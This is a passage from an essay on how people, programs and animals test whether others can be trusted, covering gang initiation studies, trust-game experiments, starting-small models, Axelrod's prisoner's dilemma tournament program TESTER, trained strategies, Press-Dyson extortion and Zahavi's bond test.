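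Campana and Federico Varese looked for this effect in police wiretaps of two groups, a Neapolitan Camorra clan with 51 members and about 1,400 recorded contacts, and a Russian mafia group with 22 members and 295 contacts. Campana reports in the RCMP article that pairs who had shared information about violent acts cooperated more often, even on work such as money laundering, where violence is no use. Sharing this information predicted cooperation more strongly than kinship did. The wiretaps can't show whether the sharing came before the trust, though, since people may also confide in those they already trust.

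### An experiment with hawks and doves

Gambetta and Przepiorka tested the mechanism with 186 students in a laboratory at the University of Bologna. Two players each decide whether to trust the other or stay out. If either stays out, both get €4.50. If both trust, a coin toss puts one of them in charge of the proceeds. That player can share, in which case each gets €6.50, or defect, in which case the defector gets €8.50 and the partner loses €1. A selfish player who expects a selfish partner would get €3.75 on average from trusting, so stays out.

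The students played eight rounds, with a new partner each time. The 94 who defected in three or more rounds were then labelled "hawks", and the other 92 "doves". The doves were a mixed group because they included students who had mostly stayed out. In the next nine rounds the computer showed each player the partner's label. In the last nine, players chose whether to reveal their own.

For some of the students, a label had no further consequences. For the others, after a round in which both players had trusted, a revealed hawk's partner could pay €0.50 to fine the hawk €4. Two revealed hawks could fine each other, and each could choose to do so only if the other did. The fine represents a tip-off to the police.

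Without the fine, hawks mostly defected against each other. With it, they cooperated significantly more, even when they had no choice about revealing their labels. Hawks who chose to reveal their labels cooperated with one another about as often as doves did. The fine has this effect because a hawk who defects and is fined ends up with €4.50 instead of the €6.50 from sharing, so sharing earns more if more than half of partners would punish a defection. The threat depends on some willingness to punish at a loss, because the victim gains nothing by spending €0.50 after the defection.

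The researchers expected hawks to reveal their labels more often when the fine made this useful, but they revealed them less often. Most hid a record that their partners would have guessed anyway. The high rate of cooperation among hawks who volunteered their labels therefore comes from a small, self-selected group, who may have differed from other hawks in more than their willingness to reveal. The rounds with automatic labels are better evidence of the fine's effect, and in those rounds hawks still cooperated less than doves.

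The volunteers understood that giving a partner a weapon can benefit the giver, but most of the students apparently did not. A gang that makes every recruit commit a crime doesn't need recruits to understand this. The practice also makes a pass harder to interpret, because a recruit who behaves well afterwards may be loyal or afraid of what the others could report.

### What a test tells the person tested

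Asking a question also reveals something about the asker. A Belfast driver who asked the way in a strange district in effect told people there that he came from the other community, which drivers said could get their cars stoned. Samuel Bell, whom gunmen killed in 1991, had removed his taxi's roof sign, as many drivers did, because killers could use such signs to work out a driver's religion. Government inspectors also rode as customers to catch unlicensed drivers, so the passenger a driver was sizing up might be testing him.

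A test also shows what the tester is worried about. A robber who fails a driver's question can find out the answer before his next attempt. An undercover officer who is ordered to commit a crime learns that the gang has doubts about him, and may also obtain evidence of a conspiracy. A good test therefore tends to become less effective with use, and this happens fastest when mimics talk to each other.

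Honest people also learn from a test that the tester doesn't trust them. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, measured how people react to this. In their game, one player, the agent, has 120 points and decides how many to give up. A second player, the principal, receives two points for each point the agent gives up. Before the agent decides, the principal can impose a minimum or leave the agent free. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points in different versions of the game.

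A selfish agent who is free gives nothing, so a minimum can only help against such agents. But most agents gave less when the principal imposed one. With a minimum of 10, agents gave about 23 points on average when free and about 17.5 when restricted. A lower minimum reduced giving more, because it provoked the same resentment but guaranteed less. A minimum of 20 guaranteed enough to make up for most of the loss. Most agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Many principals seem to have anticipated this, since most chose not to restrict the agent, as Falk and Kosfeld reported in *Distrust* (2004), an earlier version of the paper.

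A minimum differs from a test because imposing it doesn't reveal what the agent is like. But a visible test conveys the same insulting message, which seems to matter more than the restriction. In later experiments on informal agreements, the negative effect of control disappeared when the minimum bound both parties. A driver who shows a licence before questioning a passenger might cause less offence for the same reason.

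In the taxi example, offending even a small share of good passengers can make a test not worthwhile. Suppose the driver is 80% sure that a stranger is a good passenger and can ask the earlier question, which 90% of good passengers and 30% of bad ones pass. Accepting everyone is worth 1.8 on average and accepting only those who pass is worth 1.98, so asking adds 0.18. But suppose one in ten of the good passengers who pass is annoyed enough to do the driver as much harm as a bad passenger would. Asking and accepting those who pass is then worth about 1.55, less than accepting everyone without asking. The question stops being worthwhile once more than about 4% of the good passengers who pass react this way.

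About 17% of the accepted passengers now cause harm, compared with about 8% if nobody had taken offence. The driver may not notice that offence caused the increase, and may take the higher figure as proof that passengers are worse than expected and that the questions should be tougher. A principal who always imposes the minimum can make the same mistake by treating low transfers as evidence about agents when they are partly a response to control. Comparing tested people with untested ones would reveal the error, but a tester who distrusts everybody tests everybody, and so has no untested people to compare.

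The distortion can also go the other way, because a bad passenger who knows the driver is watching may behave well until the driver relaxes.

### Who could afford to pass?

When choosing a test for people who want to pass, the tester has to work out who would find it worthwhile to do what passing requires, which isn't necessary when testing valves. Past pass rates are not enough, since they describe how mimics behaved before they knew about the test. The tester needs a model of a mimic's goals and beliefs to estimate what the mimic would gain by passing and have to give up to fake the answer. Avoiding offence takes a nested model, because the tester has to consider what an honest person will think of the tester for asking.

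But a tester can use a good test without having done this thinking. A gang can demand a crime from every recruit because it always has, long after anyone last considered what police officers are allowed to do. Trial and error can also produce a good test. If drivers drop the questions that robbers get past, the questions they keep will tend to have answers that are hard to fake, even though nobody planned it. Natural selection appears to have made some animal signals reliable in much the same way.

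It would be easier to see how much a machine had itself contributed to a well-chosen test after a sign had stopped being reliable. Once killers have used a Catholic pub as cover, a driver who follows a fixed rule will keep accepting men who come out of it. A driver who understands why the pub used to be reassuring can look for something that strangers from another part of the city would still find hard to fake, such as being on first-name terms with the barman.

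## Testing with small stakes first

A taxi driver usually meets a stranger only once, so any test has to come before the ride. People who will deal with each other repeatedly can instead trust the other party with something small and see what happens. *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) points out that microcredit lenders typically do this. A new borrower gets a very small loan, and larger ones follow if the borrower repays. Economists call this starting small. The first loan gives the borrower a real chance to cheat, and the lender sees whether the borrower takes it, so the lender doesn't need to find a sign of trustworthiness that is hard to fake.

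*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies how people decide whether to trust somebody whose motives they don't know, when that person can show reliability only through actions. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) summarises one of Sobel's models, in which a lender chooses the size of each loan and the borrower, who may be a friend or an enemy, either invests the money or defaults. In equilibrium the loans gradually grow. But an enemy also has a reason to repay for a while, since each repayment makes the next loan larger. Sobel therefore also works out when somebody would benefit from sacrificing a good reputation for an immediate gain.

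### Behaving well until it pays to stop

The standard analysis of this counter-move concerns a reputation for toughness, not honesty. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) consider a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors, one in each market. If a competitor enters, the store gets 0 by giving way or −1 by fighting a price war. If nobody enters, the store gets more than 1. In their worked case, a competitor that enters gains 1/2 if the store gives way and loses 1/2 if it fights.

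If everyone knows these payoffs, the store never fights. It has no reason to fight the last competitor, because nobody is left to deter. Fighting the second-to-last would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier competitor.

Now suppose that competitors see a 1 in 10 chance that the store enjoys price wars. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight early on, because giving way would reveal that it is ordinary. Competitors foresee this and stay out until only three of them are left. The first of those three enters, and an ordinary store fights with probability 1/3. A fight raises the probability that the store enjoys fighting from 0.1 to

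0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3) = 0.25

An ordinary store always gives way to the last competitor. A 10% doubt therefore protects it from all but the last three competitors, however many there are.

A similar doubt can make selfish players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, as Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*. A simplified case gives the idea. Take ten rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that the partner either defects every time or plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. A selfish player who cooperates until the last round and then defects gets 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 against tit-for-tat. Defecting from the start gets only 14. Against a constant defector, trying cooperation once and then giving up gets 9, and defecting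 throughout gets 10. If q is the probability of tit-for-tat, cooperating at first is better when

32q + 9(1 − q) > 14q + 10(1 − q)

which holds whenever q is above 1/19. In the full model the selfish partner also has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, so cooperation spreads further. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, note that in a long enough game the principled players can be very rare. They need not exist at all, provided that people suspect others of believing in them. When Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 model in the laboratory, it predicted play fairly well.

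This is bad news for a tester, who learns nothing from early good behaviour if both types are certain to show it.

### How fast the stakes can rise

The tester has some control over whether a partner waits to cheat, because a partner will wait only if the later opportunity is good enough. In Hua and Watson's model, a manager chooses the size of a project in each period, from 0 to 1. If the worker cooperates on a project of size α, each gets α. If the worker cheats, the worker takes αx, the manager loses money and the relationship ends. Only the worker knows x, the temptation to cheat.

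Suppose a payoff in the next period counts for 0.9 of the same payoff now. Cooperating forever at full size is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so a worker with x above 10 will cheat sooner or later. Take a worker with x = 12. Cheating now yields 12α, while cooperating now and cheating on the next project, of size α′, yields α + 0.9 × 12α′. The worker has no reason to wait if

12α ≥ α + 10.8α′

so the next project can be at most 1.9% larger than this one. At that rate, going from a hundredth of full size to full size takes about 250 periods. A worker with x = 20 is in more of a hurry and would not wait for anything less than a 5.6% rise. The greediest workers are therefore the easiest to expose.

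But a manager may not stick to such a slow plan. If every untrustworthy worker believed the plan and cheated at once, only honest workers would remain in the second period, and the manager would want to give them full-sized projects immediately. An untrustworthy worker who expects this will wait to cheat. Hua and Watson therefore look for plans that the manager would not want to revise. In these plans, projects start small and grow gradually to full size.

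In Joel Watson's earlier models, each of two partners is unsure whether the other is trustworthy. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, showed that a strong condition ruling out plans the partners would renegotiate picks out a single equilibrium, in which they start small. In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), he studied the most efficient equilibria instead. In these, trustworthy and untrustworthy partners quickly become distinguishable, and two trustworthy partners can end up cooperating however pessimistic they were at the start.

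### A worked case with three levels of trust

Kartal and colleagues built a version small enough to solve completely and to run with students. In each round, the sender chooses no trust or one of three levels of trust, and the receiver then either returns the trust or defaults. The baseline payoffs are below, with the sender's payoff first.

| Sender's choice | Receiver returns | Receiver defaults |
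|---|---|---|
| **No trust** | 24, 15 | 24, 15 |
| **Low** | 32, 22 | 20, 42 |
| **Medium** | 44, 36 | 12, 72 |
| **High** | 56, 42 | 0, 80 |

The game continues after each round with probability 0.75, so the sender gives the next round a weight of 0.75. The receiver's payoffs also shrink by a third every round, which brings the receiver's weight down to 0.5. One receiver in eight always returns, and the theory assumes that the rest care only about money.

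Consider first a sender who can choose only high trust or none. Never trusting is worth 24 / (1 − 0.75) = 96. Trusting a receiver who always returns is worth 56 / (1 − 0.75) = 224. With a selfish receiver, the sender gets 0 in the first round and 24 a round afterwards, which is worth 0.75 × 96 = 72. If p is the probability that the receiver always returns, the sender should trust when

224p + 72(1 − p) ≥ 96

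or when p is at least 24/152, about 0.158. One in eight is only 0.125, so trusting is worth 91 and the sender should refuse.

When low trust is available, a selfish receiver's choice depends on what it expects a return to lead to. Defaulting at once yields 42 and then 15 a round, worth 57 in all. Returning yields 22 now and, if the sender then moves up to medium trust, lets the receiver default at that level, for a total of 22 + 0.5 × 87 = 65.5. If the sender always moved up after one return, every selfish receiver would return and the sender would learn nothing from it.

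If the sender always repeated low trust once before moving up, returning would be worth only 54.75, so every selfish receiver would default immediately. A return would then prove that the receiver was honest, so the sender would want to skip the repetition and jump to high trust. But selfish receivers who expected that jump would return after all.

The equilibrium therefore needs some unpredictability on both sides. In the one that reveals the receiver's type fastest, the sender follows a first return with low trust again 34 times in 43 and with medium trust otherwise. This makes returning worth exactly 57 to a selfish receiver, who returns with probability 3/11. Bayes' rule then gives the sender's belief after a return:

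(1/8) / (1/8 + 7/8 × 3/11) = 11/32 ≈ 0.34

At this belief, repeating low trust and moving up to medium are both worth 128 to the sender. Repeating low trust is better at lower beliefs, and moving up is better at higher ones.

Selfish receivers always default on medium trust, because doing so gets them 87, more than they could get by waiting for high trust. A receiver who returns medium trust must therefore be honest, and the sender can choose high trust from then on. Testing this way is worth about 105 to the sender at the outset, compared with 96 for never trusting. It would be worthwhile even if only about one receiver in 25 were honest.

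### What the students did

The experiment involved 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. Half played a gradual game with all three levels of trust, and the other half played an all-or-nothing game with only high trust or none. Each session had eight senders and eight receivers. One receiver was a computer that always returned, and everyone knew this. Players changed partners after each match, for up to 25 matches, and the analysis leaves out the first ten.

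Each game had four versions. One used the baseline payoffs. Another increased the sender's loss from defaults, so that the sender lost 20 if a receiver defaulted on high trust. A third reduced the sender's gain from a return. The last kept those reduced gains and replaced three of the human receivers with computers that always defaulted.

The table's second column gives the minimum share of human receivers who would have to be honest for full trust to be worthwhile in the all-or-nothing game. The third gives the share of gradual-game matches lasting at least two rounds in which the sender's moves fitted the predicted pattern of testing. The last two show joint payoffs on a scale where 0 means no trust and 1 means high trust returned in every round.

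| Version | Honest humans needed | Tested as predicted | Joint payoff, gradual | Joint payoff, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.8% | 55.8% | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Costlier defaults | 15.0% | 46.3% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Smaller gains | 23.8% | 48.3% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Smaller gains, three defaulting computers | 41.7% | 57.7% | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Random moves would have fitted the predicted pattern in about 11% of matches. Senders tested gradually in 55% to 75% of matches if other gradual patterns count, such as starting at medium trust. Senders earned more with the predicted pattern than with the alternatives, and they earned least when they started with high trust.

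Gradual testing raised joint payoffs only in the last version, where most all-or-nothing senders refused to trust anybody. It lowered them in the baseline version, where enough students reciprocated high trust to make full trust a reasonable gamble. The all-or-nothing senders mostly took that gamble, while the gradual senders played the early rounds for small stakes. The differences in the two middle versions were not statistically significant.

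Receivers also returned high trust less often when the sender could have chosen a smaller stake. Kartal and colleagues suggest that receivers may have taken frequent testing as a sign of distrust, much as they did a minimum payment in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment. They also acknowledge that the gradual game may simply have made the incentives easier to understand.

Many receivers pretended. In the first round of a match in the baseline game, human receivers returned low trust 59% of the time but medium trust only 29% of the time. Many explained in a questionnaire that they had copied the computer when the sender chose low trust, hoping that the sender would choose a higher level next. These receivers considered how the sender would interpret their behaviour, so the experiment is arguably better evidence of strategic reasoning by the people tested than by the testers.

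### When players set the stakes themselves

In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson let both players influence the size of the test. Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma twice, with ten units of stakes to divide between the two rounds. Both students proposed a division, and the computer used one of the proposals without showing whose it was. The researchers compared these students with 110 others who had played the same game with divisions that the computer drew at random.

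Joint payoffs were highest when roughly a third of the stakes were in the first round. Moving stakes to the second round makes it safer to cooperate in the first and leaves more to gain from a partner who cooperated. But if the first round is worth almost nothing, cooperating in it is little evidence that a player can be trusted, because an untrustworthy player gives up little by doing it.

The students started small more often as they played more games. In the first six games, 61% of the 44 students in the main sessions put more of the stakes in the first round on average, and 36% put more in the second. In the last six games, 54% put more in the second. In a longer session with 22 other students, the share starting small rose from 45% to 64% over 40 games. This looks like learning from results, and a player can learn that small first stakes work without understanding why.

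Students may also have learned about their partners from the choice of stakes. In the last ten games, pairs with a fairly even division earned about 19% more when students had proposed it than when the computer had drawn it. Part of this difference could be selection, since students who proposed even divisions may have been more cooperative anyway. But a student whose own proposal had not been used could tell what the partner had proposed. In the last ten games, students who learned this way that their partner also wanted a fairly even division were more likely to cooperate in the first round. Over all twenty games this effect was close to zero, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

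### A rule that looks the same

Working out the right sequence of stakes from scratch takes a nested model, because how long a selfish receiver will pretend to be trustworthy depends on what the receiver expects the sender to do next. But anyone can follow the rule "start low and go up after each success." A loan officer can apply it from a printed schedule without thinking about borrowers at all, and a program can apply it with a few lines of code.

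The experiment with 684 students rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that all senders followed one schedule regardless of whom they faced. Adding three computers that always defaulted cut the share of senders' opening choices at medium or high trust from about 27% to 4%. But senders could have made the same adjustment by considering only how many receivers would default, not why. Kartal and colleagues changed the senders' payoffs and the number of computers, but the human receivers had the same payoffs, and the same reason to pretend, in every version.

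Changing that reason would be more revealing. Suppose the receiver's payoffs shrank by two-thirds each round instead of one-third, so that the receiver's weight on the next round fell from 0.5 to 0.25. Defaulting on low trust would then be worth 42 + 0.25 × 20 = 47 to a selfish receiver, while returning it and then defaulting on high trust in the next round would be worth only 22 + 0.25 × 85 = 43.25. No selfish receiver would pretend to be honest, so one return would prove honesty and the sender should jump straight from low trust to high. The sender's own payoffs would not change. A sender who climbed one level at a time out of habit would still stop at medium.

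If the final round were known, the two kinds of sender would change their stakes in opposite directions. Near the end, a selfish receiver has little left to gain from a good reputation and a strong reason to exploit the sender's trust. Kartal and colleagues note that, in standard models with a fixed number of rounds, the sender becomes less willing to trust as the game goes on, even if the receiver has a perfect record. A sender following a rule of raising the stake after each success would instead risk the most when the receiver had the least reason to cooperate.

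An experimenter could also make the first stake so small that no receiver would risk their reputation by keeping it. A tester following the rule would count its return as a success and raise the stakes, while one who considered how little the receiver was tempted would see that they had learned nothing about whether to trust the receiver with more.

The timing of an adjustment also matters. In the gradual games, the share of matches that fitted the predicted pattern rose considerably over the first ten matches, which could reflect better reasoning or just experience of what had worked. A sender who hears about the receivers' new payoffs and changes course in the next match has had no results under those payoffs to learn from.

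## Programs and animals that test by a fixed rule

A computer program a few lines long can test an opponent, classify it by its response and exploit it, without containing anything that resembles a thought about the opponent. David Gladstein entered one such program, TESTER, in the second of the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Contestants submitted programs to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against one another, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the program with the highest total won. Tit for tat had won the first tournament against 13 other entries and a program that moved at random, and the second drew 62 entries. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) describes TESTER as a search for "softies".

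### TESTER move by move

TESTER defects on the first move and cooperates on the next two. If the opponent keeps cooperating, TESTER defects on every second move from the fourth onwards. If the opponent ever defects, TESTER cooperates once, which Axelrod calls an apology, and then plays tit for tat for the rest of the match.

Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second*, part of an open-source library of prisoner's dilemma programs, contains two versions of TESTER. One follows Axelrod's published description and the other follows the original Fortran code. From the fourth move, the described version reverses its own previous move, while the Fortran version defects whenever it has cooperated on more than half of its moves so far. Against an opponent that never defects, both rules produce the same alternation, and they would differ only if a random error flipped one of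 TESTER's moves. After an accidental defection, the Fortran version would cooperate for longer to restore the balance between cooperation and defection.

The table gives the described version's scores in matches of 200 rounds, the length Axelrod used in his first tournament. Two players who always cooperate score 600 points each.

| Opponent | TESTER | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 800 | 300 |
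| Tit for two tats (defects only after two defections in a row) | 800 | 300 |
| Tit for tat | 599 | 599 |
| Another TESTER | 598 | 598 |
| Never forgives (cooperates until the first defection, then always defects) | 202 | 207 |
| Always defects | 199 | 204 |

Against tit for tat, TESTER gets 5 points on the first move and 0 on the second, when tit for tat copies its defection. Both cooperate from then on, so TESTER scores only one point less than if it had cooperated from the start. Against an unconditional cooperator, TESTER defects in half the rounds and averages 4 points a round.

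The player that never forgives also cooperates on the first move and defects on the second. TESTER apologises on the third move but gets 0 again. It then switches to tit for tat, so both players defect for the remaining 197 rounds. TESTER scores 398 points fewer than it would have without the opening defection. It can detect an unforgiving opponent only by defecting against it, which makes the opponent defect for the rest of the game.

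Whether testing raises TESTER's score therefore depends on the mix of opponents. Tit for tat would get 600 points a match against an unconditional cooperator, another tit for tat or a player that never forgives. If 5% of opponents cooperate unconditionally and the rest play tit for tat, TESTER averages about 9 points a match more than tit for tat would. If another 3% never forgive, TESTER averages about 3 points less than tit for tat. The advantage disappears once just over 2% of opponents never forgive.

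TESTER also treats defections as retaliation when they are not. When it plays a copy of itself, both programs defect on the first move. They move at the same time, so neither can be responding to the other, but each apologises as if the other had retaliated. TESTER also apologises to a player that always defects, because its code checks whether the other player has defected but not why.

The library's Fortran-based version of TESTER classifies the opponent only by a single true-or-false value, which the programmers named "patsy". The name has no effect on the program's moves. Of the four grades of tester, TESTER clearly belongs to the fixed-rule grade.

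### A fixed rule against better-informed opponents

TESTER came 46th in the second tournament, but it badly hurt the scores of programs that had looked promising in Axelrod's analysis of the first. Tit for two tats would have beaten tit for tat in the first tournament, but it finished 24th in the second, partly because it never retaliates against a player who avoids defecting twice in a row.

TESTER also exploited three more sophisticated programs. They used Leslie Downing's idea of estimating how the opponent responds to each move and then choosing the move that scores best. TESTER cooperated just over half the time after they cooperated, so they calculated that they should keep cooperating. As long as they did, they had no data on how TESTER responded to a defection. If they had defected on the second move, TESTER would have apologized and cooperated for nearly 200 rounds. These programs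 had a behaviour model, the grade above a fixed rule like TESTER's, and were still exploited. A program's results are therefore a poor guide to how much it represents about its opponents.

Craig Feathers's entry, TRANQUILIZER, which came 27th, tested more cautiously. It usually cooperates for the first dozen or two moves before trying a defection. In the library's reconstruction, it has about a 5% chance of defecting in any round while things are going well, and it keeps a running average of its payoff in the round after each of these defections. If the opponent keeps cooperating, the chance climbs towards 25%. If the opponent always retaliates, the chance returns to about 5% once cooperation resumes. TRANQUILIZER is a simple behaviour-model tester because it tracks the payoffs that follow its own probes.

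Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs working again and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat still came first overall and won 63% of the runs. TESTER rose ten places to 36th, and only one other entry moved as far. Axelrod had run his tournament once, so chance may explain some of the difference. Knight and colleagues also suggest that older compilers may have interpreted the code differently.

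TESTER was more useful as a test of other programs than as a competitor. In Axelrod's analysis, a program's scores against five opponents, including TESTER and TRANQUILIZER, accounted for 98% of the variation in overall scores, and 96% in the rerun.

These rankings depend on which programs compete and how the tournament is organized. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, took the scores from Axelrod's first tournament and imagined splitting the 15 programs into three groups, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit for tat won in only 11% of the 756,756 possible splits. When Knight and colleagues put the original entries into a field of 272 programs, tit for tat came 57th and TESTER 155th.

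### Strategies that nobody wrote

Machine learning produced 11 of the top 13 programs in that larger field. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes how these programs were trained. The researchers usually started with 40 candidate programs, played each against a large collection of opponents, kept the ten best, and made new candidates by combining and randomly altering the survivors. They repeated this for 500 generations.

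The winning program is a lookup table. It lists one move for each of the 64 possible combinations of the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and its own last two moves. The opponent's first two moves are fixed after the second round, so the program in effect uses them to choose one of four 16-entry tables for the rest of the game. Harper and colleagues found that lookup tables using the opponent's first two moves generally beat those without them.

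The table lists only what to do. It doesn't predict the opponent's next move, so nothing in it could be right or wrong about the opponent. It could arguably still be called a model of the opponent, because the best reply to an opening depends on how players who open that way tend to continue, and training must have left some trace of those tendencies in the table. But if the payoffs changed, the table would need more training, while a player with a separate prediction could combine it with the new payoffs and choose again.

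The question is harder to answer for some of the other trained programs. One is a small neural network that takes in 17 facts about the match, such as how often the opponent has defected, and passes them through five internal units. Those units might amount to an estimate of the opponent's type, but we can't tell from the network's high scores, because the lookup table scores even higher without such an estimate.

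The best trained programs do not test their opponents as TESTER does. They never defect first, so they score 600 points against an unconditional cooperator when 1,000 are available. Training may have produced this behavior because some of the training opponents retaliated harshly. By the earlier arithmetic, a few such opponents are enough to make an opening defection lose points on average.

Harper and colleagues did get a test when they trained some programs for a different goal, taking over a simulated population. Successful programs in this population leave copies that replace others. Two of the resulting programs use a handshake, in which they open with a set sequence of moves and then cooperate only with an opponent that has played the expected sequence. A program that helps only its own copies is well placed to take over, so training for spread produced a way to recognise copies even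 though the researchers had not asked for one.

It seems reasonable to count the handshake as a test, even though nobody chose it for what the response would reveal. Selection took the place of a designer, since the opening moves survived because of what the responses to them revealed.

### An opponent that only adapts

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson, 2012) shows that a player who remembers only the last round can force an unfair split on an opponent, however the opponent plays. The result seems to show where adaptation is no longer enough and a player has to reason about other minds.

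Mutual defection gives each player a payoff of 1. In one of these strategies, the extortioner's average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as the opponent's does. The second column below gives the extortioner's probability of cooperating. The third column gives the change in that probability from the last round, counting it as 1 if the extortioner cooperated then and 0 if it defected. The last column is the extortioner's payoff above 1 minus three times the opponent's payoff above 1.

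| Last round | Chance of cooperating next | Change | Own excess − 3 × opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the opponent defected | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long match, the changes average zero because a probability cannot keep rising or falling forever. Each number in the last column is 26 times the change beside it, so the last column averages zero too. The extortioner's excess is therefore exactly three times the opponent's, whatever strategy the opponent uses.

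If the opponent always defects, it and the extortioner each score 1 a round. If it always cooperates, it scores 21/11, or about 1.91, and the extortioner scores 41/11, or about 3.73. Any change in the opponent's play that raises its own score raises the extortioner's by three times as much. An opponent that adjusts its play in whatever direction raises its own score will therefore tend to move towards full cooperation, where the gap between the two scores is widest.

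Press and Dyson concluded that an opponent could do better only if it had a theory of mind, meaning that it could attribute beliefs and goals to others and act on them. Such an opponent could recognise that the extortioner also wants points, and refuse to cooperate until the extortioner offered better terms. The match would then resemble an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing.

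Refusing helps only if the extortioner can change. Against a program with those four probabilities fixed in its code, a player can get at most 1.91 a round, and one who holds out for more loses 0.91 a round and gains nothing by it. A theory of mind is useful here for judging whether the extortioner can change.

A player can also resist extortion without having a theory of mind. Tit for tat's long-run average always equals its opponent's, and the only equal scores that satisfy the extortioner's threefold rule are 1 and 1. Copying the extortioner's moves therefore leads both players to mutual defection. If the extortioner gave way as a result, tit for tat would have won better terms without attributing a goal to its opponent. Resistance to extortion is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind.

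Extortion also scores poorly against a varied set of opponents. Two extortioners of this kind get only 1 point each per round when they play each other. In Harper and colleagues' 176-program tournament, one extortionate program outscored about 151 of its 175 opponents head to head, but no program of that kind was among the 15 highest scorers. Training programs for high scores didn't produce extortioners, though Harper and colleagues think that training them for the largest margin over each opponent might.

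### Animals that impose on a partner

The biologist Amotz Zahavi described a similar test among animals in *The Testing of a Bond* (1977). An animal that depends on a mate or an ally needs to know whether the partner is committed, and a friendly display may take little effort. Zahavi proposed that animals find out by imposing on the partner, which will put up with the nuisance if it gets a lot from the relationship and will leave or retaliate if it gets little. The Creativity Post's *Creative Ways to Find out Whether You Can Still Trust Your Partner* compares this with judging how much an employer values you by your salary rather than by praise, which costs the employer nothing.

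Zahavi, who had spent years watching group-living birds called Arabian babblers, argued in *The Auk* that an animal receiving a signal can never be sure whether the signaller's interests match its own, so it should always check that the signal is reliable. Great apes may do something similar when they tease each other playfully. Teasing annoys the companion slightly, and the companion's response may show the state of their relationship.

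The bond test resembles TESTER's opening move, but a tolerant response indicates to TESTER that the opponent is safe to exploit, and to Zahavi's animals that the partner is worth keeping. An observer can't tell the two kinds of test apart from the response alone and has to watch what the tester does next. If an animal pecks its mate and then behaves the same way however the mate responds, the peck was probably not a test.

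Natural selection can establish a bond test even if no animal understands it. Suppose 60% of potential partners are committed. An animal raises 4 young with a committed partner, 1 with an uncommitted partner that deserts, and 2 if it rejects a partner and finds another late in the season. Animals that accept every partner raise 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 young on average.

Now suppose that some animals inherit a habit of pestering a new partner and leaving if it objects, and that 90% of committed partners and 20% of uncommitted ones put up with this. These animals keep a committed partner 54% of the time and an uncommitted one 8% of the time, and they leave in the other 38% of cases. They raise

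0.54 × 4 + 0.08 × 1 + 0.38 × 2 = 3.0

young on average, or 2.9 if pestering uses up energy worth 0.1. If the young inherit the habit, it will spread from 1% of the population to half in about 130 generations. The difference of 0.2 before costs is the value of information, but no animal works it out. The animals that test simply leave more descendants.

Selection can also remove a test that has stopped working. If uncommitted partners evolved to put up with pestering 80% of the time, the testers would raise only 2.66 young and the habit would decline. But the decline would take generations, and in the meantime each animal that had inherited the habit would keep pestering its partners and relying on the result.

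Axelrod simulated this kind of selection with his tournament entries, giving each program copies in proportion to its score. The bottom third, which included TESTER, had almost vanished by the fiftieth generation. A more successful exploiter called HARRINGTON, which had finished eighth, kept spreading for about 200 generations. By then the programs it exploited were dying out, and HARRINGTON was extinct by the thousandth generation. Testing for good partners avoids this weakness of testing for victims because it does not wipe out the programs it depends on.

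### Where the reasoning was done

TESTER may still be evidence of strategic reasoning by Gladstein, rather than by the program. Everyone who entered the second tournament had received Axelrod's report on the first, which explained that forgiving programs would have done very well. Axelrod thinks that some contestants concluded that they should be forgiving, while others concluded that they should take advantage of those who were. To reach the second conclusion, a contestant had to predict what other readers would conclude from the same report. Axelrod inferred these lessons from how the entries played, so we can only guess at Gladstein's own reasons, but such reasoning would produce a program that probes for opponents it can exploit.

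The same reply works less well for the trained lookup table. Harper and colleagues decided how many past moves it would use, which opponents it would face and what counted as success, but not what it should do after any particular history. If one of its 64 entries looks shrewd, no designer worked out why it should be there, just as a babbler's ancestors did not work out the bond test.

TESTER's opening defection doesn't show strategic reasoning by the program, because Gladstein did all the thinking about other players before the program played any of them. After it finished 46th, Gladstein could work out which opponents had held a grudge and write a different program for a third tournament, but TESTER itself would have opened with a defection again. A defender of machine reasoning can fairly object to dismissing a machine just because somebody built it. Evolution produced human brains, and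 people learn many of their best tests from parents and colleagues, so disqualifying tests that came from outside would rule out everyone's.

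## Machines built to model the people they face

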